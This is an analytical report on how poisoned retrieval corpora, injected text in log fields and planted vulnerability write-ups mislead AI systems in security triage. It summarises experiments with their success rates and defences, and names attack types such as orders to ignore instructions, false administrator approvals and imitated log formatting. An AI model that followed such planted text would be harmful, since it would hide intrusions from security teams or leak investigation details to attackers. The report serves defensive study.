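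Repeated sampling asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning, because guesses tend to vary. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions that require several facts. They replaced two of the five retrieved documents with poisoned ones and generated ten answers to each question. The poisoned answers were more alike than the clean ones, and the model assigned higher probabilities to their words, so a check that accepts confident, consistent answers would have been more likely to accept the poisoned ones. The model's attention, a measure of how strongly each part of the prompt affects the next word, also concentrated on the poisoned documents, a signal that tracing tools can use.

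Some hallucinations also escape repeated sampling. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) calls a wrong answer "entrenched" if the model gives it every time with high probability. Neither comparing samples nor checking the model's own probabilities will reveal the error. A second model from another provider may reveal it if that model has learned the right answer, but it won't have learned the answer for a newly registered domain.

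Retrieving more passages helps with hallucination caused by missing evidence. It helps against poison only if the extra passages contain relevant evidence and influence the model's answer. For a new domain, there may be no more evidence to find, and Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack remained almost as effective when the number of retrieved passages increased to 30. More passages don't necessarily make poison easier to detect either. When Giri and colleagues increased the number from three to five, their full system still caught the same 40 percent of poisoned cases, because the rest contained small factual changes with no visible signs in the text.

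### Does "adversarial hallucination" describe the attack?

In *Adversarial Hallucination Engineering*, Agarwal (2025) names the attack as a kind of hallucination. The preprint focuses on SOCs and on small groups of poisoned documents that support one another. As the number of poisoned passages among the ten retrieved rises from zero to five, the largest simulated model's rate of fabricated claims rises from 12 to 62 percent. Averaged over three model sizes, the rate of harmful changes to settings or alerts rises from 3 to 38 percent.

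However, no language model took part. Agarwal's simulator draws random outcomes from a formula, in which h is the number of poisoned passages:

P(hallucination) = p_base + αh + βh(h − 1)/2

Here p_base is the rate without an attack, α is the effect of each poisoned passage and β is an extra effect for each pair. One passage makes no pairs, three passages make three pairs and five make ten. The risk rises faster with each added passage because the formula contains a term for pairs, and the simulation can't show whether real models behave this way. The proposed defence cuts successful attacks by about 55 percent in the simulation, but this result also follows from assumed blocking rates. Agarwal calls the absolute values illustrative.

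The name may draw the attention of teams that already worry about hallucination, but it also points them towards the wrong remedies, as the preprint's own defence shows. That defence flags claims when the model is uncertain, the retrieved passages give weak support or the source has a poor reputation. Uncertainty and weak support are signs of hallucination, and a poisoned answer may show neither. Ren and colleagues measured higher confidence under attack, and a planted report can fully support its claim. Source reputation is more relevant, although Agarwal's imagined attacker gives one planted document a good reputation. "Corpus poisoning" is the more useful name because it directs teams to the documents.

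### Poison that contains no falsehood

A planted document can be factually correct. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate documents that argued for only one side of contested public issues. Human reviewers examined 252 of the 588 documents and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources. The researchers then asked 210 questions on 42 topics and labelled each answer +1 if it supported the proposal at issue, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The stance score is the average of these labels.

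Without poisoning, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scored +0.04, close to neutral. When planted documents made up about 19 percent of the argumentative documents on a topic, it scored +0.37 if they supported the proposal and −0.33 if they opposed it. A score of +0.37 means that, per hundred answers, about 37 more supported the proposal than opposed it. Even at 6 percent, the scores were +0.12 and −0.13. Four models from other companies shifted in the same directions. Fact-checking each sentence would find nothing wrong, and an answer that faithfully summarised the one-sided evidence would pass a groundedness check.

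A language model wrote the documents, and neither they nor the questions were about security. An alert usually has a correct answer, so strong evidence of an attack might outweigh a one-sided selection of documents. But selection could matter where evidence is thin. Accurate documents might give the wrong impression of a domain by describing its reputable hosting company and ordinary-looking website but omitting the stolen files it receives.

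Yang and colleagues countered the effect by giving the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and a neutral one, and telling it to weigh both sides. This brought the scores back to about +0.02 in both directions at the highest level of poisoning. The method suits public debates but would be risky for triage, because always reserving two places for documents that describe a domain as harmless would guarantee places for planted ones.

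### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

An analyst who doubts a verdict can narrow down its cause if she has the question, the answer and the passages that the system retrieved. She needs the passages exactly as they were at the time, because the corpus may have changed since.

1. Check whether any passage supports the doubtful claim. If none does, the model probably hallucinated it, or took it from its training or another tool. If a passage makes the claim about a different domain or software version, the model misread it. If a passage fully supports the claim, go to step 2.
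2. Remove that passage, keep the others and ask again several times. If the verdict changes, it depended on the passage. If it doesn't, remove every passage that makes the same claim and repeat the test. A verdict that survives this has some other cause, such as the details of the alert or the model's training.
3. Find out where the passage came from, and check its claim against a source that doesn't rely on it. If that source confirms the claim, the verdict may be right after all. If the claim was true once, the document is outdated. If it was never true, the document is either mistaken or poisoned.

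In the alert about cedar-ledger.example, the system might call the domain harmless in all ten runs when every passage is present. After the analyst removes one planted report, it might still do so in all ten, because the other report contains the same claim. After she removes both, the count might fall to two out of ten. This drop of 80 percentage points shows that the verdict depended on the two reports together. She then calls the billing company on a number from an existing contract and learns that it doesn't own the domain.

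A changed verdict in step 2 doesn't prove poisoning, since removing a correct and important passage has the same effect. The analyst can't tell a planted falsehood from an honest mistake by the text alone, and also needs the document's provenance, such as which account uploaded it, when, and whether that account added other false claims.

Step 3 depends on finding an independent source. Two threat feeds may agree because one copied the other, and an old ticket may agree because the triage system wrote it from the planted report. A new domain may have no independent source, and then the claim remains unconfirmed and is not a good reason to close the alert. One-sided documents can pass both step 1 and step 3, because the passages support the answer and their claims are true. To catch them, the analyst has to ask which evidence is missing, such as what the program on the laptop sent.

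The procedure also requires somebody to doubt the verdict first, and nobody will have a reason to start it if the system closes the alert and no one reviews it again.

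## What do experiments and real attempts show for threat intelligence and alert triage?

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on general-knowledge questions, where a wrong answer doesn't hide an intruder. A SOC needs to know the suppression rate, which is the share of attack alerts escalated with a clean corpus that the system closes when the corpus is poisoned.

suppression rate = attack alerts escalated with the clean corpus but closed with the poisoned one / attack alerts escalated with the clean corpus

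Suppose a system receives 100 attack alerts. With a clean corpus, it escalates 80 and wrongly closes 20. With a poisoned corpus, it closes the same 20 plus 16 of the 80 it had escalated, so the suppression rate is 16/80, or 20 percent. Without the clean run, a researcher would attribute all 36 closures to the attacker, including the 20 alerts that the system misses anyway. Few studies of security systems report the suppression rate, and in some studies the model cannot close alerts.

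### Worse advice about an attack already detected

*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) describes an attack on a system that protects networks of small connected devices, such as cameras and industrial controllers. A random forest, a conventional classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, identifies attacks from the network traffic. The system then retrieves a short description of the identified attack and the specifications of the device that has to stop it. ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses both, along with the traffic data, to explain the attack and recommend countermeasures.

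The researchers corrupted the descriptions without adding any obvious falsehood. They used a program to swap words for near-synonyms until BERT, a smaller language model trained to recognise the descriptions, misclassified one attack as another. They then replaced the original descriptions with the reworded ones. This attack requires no access to ChatGPT, but the attacker must be able to overwrite entries in the corpus, whereas PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG only add texts.

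Human scorers rated the answers out of ten for their analysis, countermeasures, technical depth and clarity. The average score fell from 9.73 to 8.69 on one dataset of recorded traffic and from 9.67 to 8.43 on another. Scores from eight language models fell less, from 9.85 to 9.23 and from 9.69 to 8.62. In one example, the program changed five words in the description of port scanning, in which an attacker probes a machine to find which services it runs. ChatGPT still pointed out the suspicious traffic, but it no longer recommended a tool made for detecting port scans and left out some of the configuration instructions.

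The attack couldn't hide an alert, because the random forest had already detected the intrusion and the prompt told ChatGPT which attack it was. Ikbarieh, Gupta and Mahalal (2025) introduced the system in *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks*. They didn't use language models for detection because the models need too much computing power for IoT and industrial IoT networks, and this also kept poisoned text from affecting detection.

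Even the drop of about one point is uncertain. The researchers did the human scoring themselves, and the template for the model judges put the answer from the clean corpus first. The paper also doesn't describe a second set of answers from the clean corpus, which would have shown how much the scores vary without an attack.

### False labels on past traffic

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to real triage because the model itself decides whether traffic is harmless. The system judges network flows, which are statistical summaries of connections between machines. Its corpus holds 2,000 descriptions of past flows, with 200 for each of nine kinds of attack and 200 for benign traffic. For every new flow, the system retrieves the five most similar records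 with their labels, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, chooses one of the ten categories.

To poison the corpus, the researchers copied attack records, changed their labels to "benign" and added the copies. Each copy works like a falsified past case. It closely resembles new traffic from the same kind of attack, so the system is likely to retrieve it. The attacker in this scenario can query the system and add records, perhaps through a shared feed, but can't change the model.

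The paper measures the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flows given a label that deserve it) and recall R (the share of flows deserving a label that receive it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro-F1, the average of this score over the ten categories, was 0.270 with the clean corpus. It fell to 0.265 when the planted records amounted to 1 percent of the corpus, to 0.225 at 10 percent and to 0.167 at 30 percent, a relative drop of 38 percent. Apurba and colleagues describe the 30 percent level, about 600 records, as an extreme case that a mature SOC would normally prevent.

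These figures show that false labels make the system classify less accurately, but they don't give a suppression rate. The paper doesn't separate attacks that the poisoned system classified as benign from attacks it mistook for another kind. Both mistakes lower the macro-F1, but the system still raises an alarm when it confuses one kind of attack with another.

The clean system was also too weak to be a good model of a working SOC. It already missed most attacks, so an attacker had few detections to suppress. XGBoost, a conventional classifier, scored 0.678 on the same flows. In a separate test on clean data, the most similar record belonged to the right category for only 17.5 percent of the flows, compared with 10 percent for a record picked at random.

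Planting one or two records left the macro-F1 unchanged to four decimal places, so probably no verdict changed. Apurba and colleagues attribute this to the clean records that the system retrieved alongside the planted ones. But their test covered 499 flows from every category, and most may never have retrieved a planted record. An attacker who plants a record to match one particular intrusion would have better odds than this test suggests, and CorruptRAG needed only one planted text per question.

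### Hostile text inside the logs

Apurba's attacker must get records into the corpus, but an attacker who writes into a log doesn't need access to the corpus because the defender's own machines record the text.

Suppose someone attacks a company's website with SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web request. The web server logs the requested address and the "user agent", a field in which a browser normally identifies itself. The attacker controls the contents of both. The commands in the address are the best evidence of the attack, but the same address can also contain a message to the model that will read the log. If the triage software deletes the address to keep the message from reaching the model, it also deletes the evidence.

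In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They generated 200 artificial logs per condition, 120 of them malicious, and added hostile text to one field of each malicious log. Some of the texts ordered the model to ignore its instructions. Others falsely claimed authority, for example by saying that an administrator had already approved the entry. A third group imitated the formatting that marks the end of a log and the start of a verdict, and a fourth looked like encoded data. They assumed that the attacker had no password, no access to the internal network and no knowledge of the exact prompt.

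The model had to classify a log, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested each task with four setups. The "plain" prompt had no protection. The "labelled" prompt marked each field and warned the model that the fields contained data, not instructions. The "filtered" version added a program that removed suspicious words, while the "fixed answers" version kept the labels and restricted the output to a few prepared answers. The table shows the percentage of malicious logs for which the two most effective kinds of text succeeded.

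| Task and hostile text | Plain | Labelled | Filtered | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classification, imitated formatting | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, imitated formatting | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation, imitated formatting | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

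The classification rows measure suppression almost directly, because an attack succeeds there when the model labels a malicious log as benign. Pandey and Bhujang don't subtract the logs that the model would have labelled benign without the hostile text, but there were probably very few. The model labelled none of the 120 malicious logs as benign when the text was a plain order to ignore instructions or looked like encoded data. The 68 percent success rate for false authority, about 82 logs, is therefore close to a true suppression rate.

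When an attack on a summary succeeded, the model usually left out the malicious activity, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a monitor that only searches for the word "benign" could miss the problem. It is unclear how often the word appeared. For attacks with imitated formatting, the paper reports a rate of zero for summaries with an explicit benign verdict, but its example of a successful attack calls the log benign. An attack on a recommendation counted as successful if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation.

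Averaged over all tasks and texts, attacks succeeded 27 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 17, 13 and 12 percent with the three protected prompts, though this order was reversed in some cases. Labelling the fields reduced the success rate of false-authority attacks on classification from 68 to 15 percent, but with fixed answers the rate was 33 percent. Restricting the output can't help if the false claim has already changed the model's judgement, because "benign" is still a permitted answer. The difference between 15 and 22 percent could be chance, since the margins of error are 7 to 9 percentage points.

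Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier research and compared its predictions with the real model's results. The simulator predicted that orders to ignore instructions would succeed on 92 percent of the logs in plain classification, but none succeeded on the real model. This is another reason to treat Agarwal's simulated SOC results as hypotheses.

Most of this hostile text is prompt injection, but a claim that an administrator has approved an entry is also false evidence. A log field could even give an innocent explanation of the attacker's behaviour without containing any instruction. This matters when deciding which alerts software may close without an analyst.

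### When the system has to retrieve the log first

In Pandey and Bhujang's test, the model read each log directly. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, an undated report that was not peer reviewed, added a retrieval step. Its system searched collections of 10, 50 or 100 logs and asked one of five small open models to summarise suspicious events. The hostile text was hidden in the user-agent field of a single log, several logs, or one log worded to resemble a security event.

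The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1 percent, but the rate varied widely between conditions. With 10 logs and one hostile entry, it succeeded in 60.4 percent of runs. With 50 logs, the system retrieved the single hostile entry every time, but no model followed it. With 100 logs, the system never retrieved the entry, so the models never saw it. A success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the system didn't retrieve the hostile entry or that the model received it and didn't follow it, and a team needs the retrieval records to tell which.

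The collections of 10 logs matter because an analyst who narrows a search to one machine and one hour may be left with only a handful of entries. Small organisations may also have few logs on a quiet day. The large collections diluted the hostile text, but a good investigation filters out most of the logs that would dilute it.

The effect of repeating the hostile text depended on the size of the collection. With 10 logs, a single hostile entry succeeded in 60.4 percent of runs and several entries in 13.6 percent. With 50 logs, a single entry never succeeded and several entries succeeded in 14 percent of runs. With 100 logs, repetition got the text into the prompt every time, but the attack succeeded in only 1.2 percent of runs. For attacks that plant false facts, Zou and colleagues found that each extra passage raised the success rate. In a small collection, a model may treat repeated instructions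 as noise and repeated claims as agreement, but neither experiment tested this.

A "success" here doesn't necessarily hide an attack either. In the published examples, the alert stayed visible and the models' responses described the events as critical, but the responses also instructed the analyst to report the events to an address that belonged to the attacker. That could be very damaging, since the analyst might send the intruder the details of the investigation.

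Apurba and colleagues found that surrounding evidence had a similar effect. Instructions added to one retrieved record changed the model's label for only 0.6 to 2.4 percent of the flows when the model also received four clean records, but for 35 to 55 percent when it received the altered record alone. The clean records helped even though many belonged to the wrong category, so their number may have mattered more than their quality.

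### Fabricated threat reports

Research on fake threat intelligence began before security teams used RAG. Janku, Xiao and Caris, in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, cite work from 2019 on preventing attackers from poisoning AI systems that process threat intelligence. In 2021, Ranade and colleagues generated fake reports with GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the reports could convince experienced professionals. Another group did similar work with GPT-Neo in 2023. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, study attacks on software that searches social networks, forums and blogs for indicators of compromise. An attacker can publish fake text on these sites and wait for the software to collect it.

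People don't reliably recognise fake reports by reading them. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters accepted most of the fake reports and judged them to be true as often as authentic ones. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a later experiment had a similar result. In *What if, behind the curtain, there is only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) generated fake intelligence with TinyLlama, a model small enough to run on modest hardware. Security professionals were right about 50 percent of the time, which is roughly what guessing would achieve if half the texts were genuine.

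Neither experiment tested whether a fake report would lead an analyst to close an alert. Analysts at work can also look up a domain or call a supplier, which participants judging isolated texts may not be able to do. Still, the results mean that whoever approves documents for the corpus needs evidence beyond how convincing the text sounds.

Janku and colleagues tried to automate the check with a tool called VeraCTI. It searches for related articles online, checks the indicators in a report against services such as VirusTotal, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the report is to be false. They tested it on 50 authentic reports, 50 fake ones written by language models, and 50 authentic ones in which they had altered important details.

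| Reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Invented by a language model | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Authentic, with altered details | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The altered reports were the hardest to recognise and are the most relevant to hiding attacks. The invented reports described threats that didn't exist, which would mostly waste an analyst's time. An attacker who wants to hide an intrusion would do better to change one indicator in a genuine report. Some of the altered reports replaced real indicators with harmless ones, though others exaggerated a threat.

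The scores would be worse in everyday use, where most reports are authentic. Suppose a team imports 1,000 reports, 10 of which contain altered details, and the rates in the table hold. The tool would recognise about 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flag 12 percent of the 990 authentic reports, or about 119. Only about one in sixteen flagged reports would be altered.

The wrongly flagged reports often described new threats that few other sources had covered. If the team automatically rejected everything the tool flagged, it could lose the first accurate warning about an attacker's new domain. The defence would then help to suppress a detection even if no document had been poisoned.

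### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

The attacks on security systems described above were all demonstrations in which researchers wrote or altered the hostile material themselves and used artificial logs, recorded traffic or their own test systems. None is a confirmed case of a planted document hiding a real attack from a security team.

To confirm such a case, an investigator would have to trace a wrong verdict back to a planted document, with the removal test and provenance check described earlier, and show that the alert came from a real attack. Other incidents can look similar but prove less:

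- If a malicious program contains text addressed to an AI analyst, somebody has attempted prompt injection. The text alone doesn't show that any model obeyed it.
- If someone submits false ratings to a reputation service, the service holds bad data. This becomes detection suppression only when a security system uses the rating to close, downgrade or exclude an alert about a real attack.
- If a code repository offers a fake exploit, it may infect whoever runs the code without influencing a model. It becomes part of a poisoned corpus when a system retrieves its false description as evidence.

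Attackers have a reason to try the last of these. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) notes that security agents often rely on public write-ups, exploit repositories, blogs and community advisories. These sources also affect how an agent judges vulnerabilities.

Public reports can't show how common successful attacks are. A successful attack leaves a closed alert with a plausible explanation, so the victim may not know about it. But there would also be no reports if nobody had carried out such an attack, so the lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden victims.

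### How much does an attacker add to ordinary errors?

Language models also make mistakes with threat intelligence that nobody has poisoned, which is arguably a more immediate problem for security teams. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. The models performed poorly on the full reports and could extract different information from the same report from one run to the next. Meng and colleagues likewise describe errors that need no attacker, which they blame on the fragmented and unstable evidence that teams collect.

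This objection affects how to interpret the experiments. When a model's answers vary by themselves, a difference between one clean run and one poisoned run, such as that in Ikbarieh and colleagues' scores, may be partly noise. When a system performs as poorly without poisoning as Apurba's, its results are weak evidence about how poisoning would affect a good one. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* concludes that success on structured knowledge questions doesn't reliably predict performance in real threat-intelligence work. It also found no study of whether models trained specifically for security resist fake reports.

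An intruder who can already edit a company's runbooks or past cases may have simpler ways to avoid detection, such as switching off an alert rule. This is a good argument against treating every internal document as the most likely route for an attack. The argument is much weaker for public sources and weaker still for logs, which an attacker can poison without any access.

Poisoning can still cause errors beyond those a model ordinarily makes. In the classification test by Pandey and Bhujang, the model recognised every malicious log when the added text was ineffective, but missed about two thirds of them when the text claimed false authority. Ordinary error can't explain the difference, because only the attacker's text changed between the two cases. The model was small and the logs were artificial, so the rate may not apply to current products.

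## When does an AI system believe that a real vulnerability is harmless?

In alert triage, the attacker's activity leaves some evidence that can contradict a planted document. Vulnerability triage usually happens before any attack, so that evidence doesn't exist yet. The system has to judge whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a particular program, and it may have only a few public write-ups to read about a new flaw.

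### Four questions that decide a vulnerability's priority

Suppose a scanner reports that the accounts department's invoicing program contains a library with a known flaw in how it reads files. The team must answer four questions, and a single false answer can postpone the repair.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | False claim that lowers the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vulnerable component present? | The program's list of components and versions | The flaw affects only other versions |
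| Can the program reach the vulnerable code? | The source code, and which functions call which | The program never uses the faulty function |
| Can an attacker exploit the flaw there? | The configuration, the surrounding protections, a test | A default setting or built-in protection blocks the attack |
| How urgent is the repair? | Reports of real attacks, and the program's importance | Nobody exploits the flaw, or exploiting it takes rare conditions |

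Ordinary scanners mainly answer the first question, by matching names and versions against a register of vulnerabilities. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) shows that a match often doesn't mean the project is affected. Its annotators examined 75 cases in which an open-source project used a component with a known vulnerability, and found that the flaw affected the project in only 22. In 38 cases, the project couldn't reach the vulnerable code. Since "not affected" is the usual answer, a false claim that a vulnerability is harmless doesn't stand out.

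Shi and colleagues then gave AI agents each project's code and the vulnerability's CVE number, and let them search the web for everything else. Nobody had poisoned any documents. Averaged over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 88 percent of the 22 affected cases and GPT-5.5 recognised 73 percent, so GPT-5.5 wrongly cleared about six. Only the other 16 could count towards GPT-5.5's suppression rate in a poisoning test on these cases.

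The urgency of a vulnerability depends on both public and private information. MeriTalk lists the five points in a decision guide from CISA: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how much damage it allows, whether they can automate the attack, how important the system is to the organisation's mission, and what a failure would mean for the public. A team knows more about the importance of its own systems than it could learn from any outside document. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) evaluated language models on this kind of decision and supplied such context in the prompt. But news of exploitation comes from outside, and a planted document could falsify it.

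### One planted write-up at a time

Park, Choi and Nam's *Poisoned Playbooks* tested how agents respond to false claims about vulnerabilities. The agents worked on 11 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver must exploit a deliberate flaw. They could search 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by vector. For each challenge, the researchers wrote one document with a false claim about the flaw or the software around it. Most existing explanations of these challenges were in Korean, so there was little competing evidence in English.

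Two generations of Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, attempted the challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro attempted some of them. In some tests the agent received the planted document directly, while in others it had to retrieve the document itself as it worked on the challenge with its usual tools. The main measure was the poison adoption rate.

When there was no correct write-up to contradict the false claim, GPT-5.3 and Gemini adopted it in all nine challenges in the comparison, and Claude did so in all five for which the researchers report its result. Only four of the nine challenges resemble detection suppression, because in those the agent dismissed a real vulnerability. In three others it looked for a weakness that didn't exist, and in the remaining two it recognised the right kind of flaw but tried to exploit it in a way that couldn't work.

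When agents had to find the document themselves, the successful planted write-ups ranked at or near the top of the search results. When the attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. Getting the write-up retrieved was therefore often easy, and the result depended on whether the agent had a reason to disbelieve it.

### Three levels of claim

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by asking what evidence an agent could use to refute a claim. In their notation, c is the claim, S is the material in front of the agent, such as source code and configuration files, and K is what the model learned in training. In words, their definition is:

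- c is **code-verifiable** if S is enough to confirm or refute it.
- c is **knowledge-verifiable** if S isn't enough, but K allows a reliable judgement.
- c is **runtime-dependent** if neither S nor K is enough.

A claim that the invoicing program never calls the faulty function is code-verifiable if the agent has the source code. A claim that a famous vulnerability is harmless is knowledge-verifiable, because the model has read about that vulnerability many times. A claim that the installed version of the database blocks the attack while it is running would be runtime-dependent if the agent could neither inspect nor test the database.

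Agents almost never believed false claims that they could check against the code. They believed false claims that could be checked against the model's own knowledge if the model didn't know enough, and some claims that misled Opus 4 did not mislead Opus 4.6. Both models consistently believed false claims that depended on runtime conditions.

The same claim can belong to different levels for different agents, because S and K are part of the definition. For example, in one of the study's challenges, all three model families accepted the false claim when they received the write-up directly. But in a full run with retrieval, the agent found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it.

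### Eleven real vulnerabilities

The researchers then planted false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. Most of the claims described a protection that supposedly stopped the attack. The table shows what Opus 4.6 did.

| Software with the vulnerability | Evidence available to the model | Cases in which it adopted the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | Extensive documentation before the end of its training | 0 of 3 |
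| React Server Components, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | Little, because the vulnerabilities were newer than its training | 7 of 7 |
| Redis | The vulnerability was new, but the model knew how Redis isolates scripts | 0 of 1 |

All 11 vulnerabilities scored at least 8.8 out of 10 for severity, so a high score didn't make the model sceptical. The most informative case is Redis, where an earlier model adopted the false claim but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of the software. A model can therefore reject a falsehood about a vulnerability it has never seen if it knows the software well.

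Newer models' training data will probably cover the seven vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 was misled about. But few reliable documents exist in the first days of a new vulnerability, when a team also has to decide whether to interrupt other work to fix it. An attacker who publishes early may face no competing account, which Park and colleagues call an information monopoly. They found that adoption of the attacker's claim fell when there was some competing evidence and reached zero when the code or the model's knowledge clearly contradicted it, though they give no figures for the cases in between.

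### How far the evidence goes

The three levels explain the results less well than the clean split between 0 and 100 percent suggests. For the real vulnerabilities, Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly based on the adoption they had observed. They moved the Redis claim to the knowledge-verifiable level because the newer model rejected it. If claims are removed from the runtime-dependent group when a model rejects them, near-universal adoption within that group partly results from how the group was defined. A better test would have people label a new set of claims before any model reads them, then check whether the labels predict the results.

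The experiment also can't separate the effect of a vulnerability's age from the effect of the kind of claim, because the three well-documented vulnerabilities were old, while the seven that misled the model were new and came with runtime-dependent claims. The sample is small, too. If the seven were a random sample of new vulnerabilities, seven adoptions out of seven would be compatible with a true adoption rate as low as 59 percent.

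In the tests with retrieval, the researchers withheld correct write-ups where necessary so that the planted one was the only one available. This reasonably simulates a vulnerability that nobody has explained yet, but many vulnerabilities become public together with an advisory and a fix from the software's maker. A triage system that retrieves the advisory has competing evidence from the start, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

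Some of the runtime-dependent claims might have been easy to check with better tools. An agent couldn't settle the claims about the recent vulnerabilities from the CVE description alone, but OpenSSL, Tika and React are open source, so it could have looked in the code for the protection that the write-up described. Park and colleagues note that none of their agents tried to inspect the exact version or test the running software. What an agent can verify therefore depends partly on its tools and on how persistently it uses them.

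The largest gap in the evidence is that the agents were trying to exploit vulnerabilities, not triage them. Nobody measured whether a triage system would lower a repair's priority after reading the same documents. Defenders have some advantages, since they can inspect their own configuration and repair a flaw without knowing whether anyone could exploit it. However, an agent that tries an exploit may notice when it fails, while a triage agent that wrongly dismisses a flaw gets no such feedback. It is reasonable to infer that triage systems have the same weakness, but the 100 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often they would fail.

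### Asking the agent what it has verified

Park and colleagues also tested a simple defence called verification prompting. They instructed the agent to sort claims into those it could verify from the available material and those it could not, before acting on any of them. On five challenges with runtime-dependent falsehoods, this cut adoption from 100 percent to zero or nearly zero. The agents marked the planted claims as unsupported and went back to strategies based on the source code.

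The agents succeeded because they could check the source code. The prompt doesn't supply missing evidence, so an agent with only a planted write-up may become more cautious without finding the right answer. In triage, the attack still fails if the system leaves the vulnerability at its original priority while the claim is unverified. But if the system lowers the priority of every flaw that nobody has proved exploitable, the attacker gets the delay even though the model didn't accept the document's claim.

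Caution also creates work for people. In a thousand scanner findings with the same proportions as the cases in *VEX-Bench*, about 707 would be harmless. Suppose 100 of those are harmless for reasons the agent can't verify. Shi and colleagues needed roughly 30 minutes to label a case by hand, and at that rate people would spend about 50 hours on these 100 findings. The five challenges also don't show how often the prompt would make an agent reject a true claim.

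Retrieving several sources made the agent substantially less likely to adopt the planted document's claim if correct documents existed for comparison. Otherwise, the agent retrieved more weak evidence about the same flaw, so the defence failed where the danger was greatest. Scoring sources by reputation might expose some planted documents, but a team that accepts only established sources may find nothing about a newly announced flaw.

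### Statements designed to silence a finding

A planted write-up works only if a model believes it, but some security documents are designed for software to read directly, including statements that a vulnerability doesn't matter. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable way to state whether a known vulnerability affects a product. It exists because so many scanner findings are harmless, and a software maker can determine this once on behalf of all its customers.

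CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires a VEX statement to name one vulnerability and at least one product, and to give a status: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A "not affected" statement should include one of five standard justifications, and must explain the reason in words if it doesn't. A customer can check some justifications much more easily than others, as the table shows.

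| Justification for "not affected" | How a customer could check it |
|---|---|
| The product doesn't contain the component | Search the product for the component |
| The component is there, but without the vulnerable code | Inspect the code or the way the maker built it |
| The product never runs the vulnerable code | Trace which functions the product calls |
| The code runs, but an attacker can't control it | Follow outside data through the product, often while it is running |
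| Built-in protections prevent the attack | Test the protections on the exact version |

The last two rows are closest to the runtime-dependent claims that misled Opus 4.6. Even the third row is difficult for specialised tools. Shi and colleagues tested a scanner that traces function calls, using the 30 cases in their set that involve the programming language Go. The scanner missed one of the seven affected cases and raised 15 false alarms.

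An engineer interviewed for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) said the only way to disprove a "not affected" statement was to build a working exploit. That is a fair description of the last two rows, but for the first row, finding the component is enough.

Several formats carry these statements. OpenSSF's *OpenVEX* is a minimal one, while the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) combines them with full advisories. CSAF 2.0 is an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153, according to OASIS, which develops CSAF. The draft of its successor, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), requires a reason for every "not affected" product, either as a code or as written text. It also defines automatic tests that reject faulty documents, such as those that give one product contradictory statuses, but a false statement can pass these tests if it is complete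 and consistent.

### Who issues the statements, and what a signature proves

Software makers are the obvious source of VEX statements, and large ones publish them routinely. Red Hat's *Redefining security data* describes changes to the company's files so that they name the exact product releases a vulnerability affects, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. But CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) also lists researchers, vulnerability coordinators, scanning tools, auditors and experienced users as possible issuers. A customer may therefore receive a statement about a product from someone who didn't help make it.

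CISA recommends a digital signature in its minimum requirements but doesn't require one. It accepts that an encrypted web connection may be enough if the customer trusts the site and knows who the author is. A signature shows who issued the document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the author was right. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) describes the justifications as assertions that the customer can accept or reject. CISA considers it reasonable to treat a maker as authoritative on its own products, but this isn't a rule of VEX.

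Maintainers of 5-Spot, a small open-source project hosted by FINOS, add a statement by proposing a new file in the project's code repository. Users can verify a signed record of where the published document came from, but the document would still pass that check if an intruder took over a maintainer's account and got a false statement accepted.

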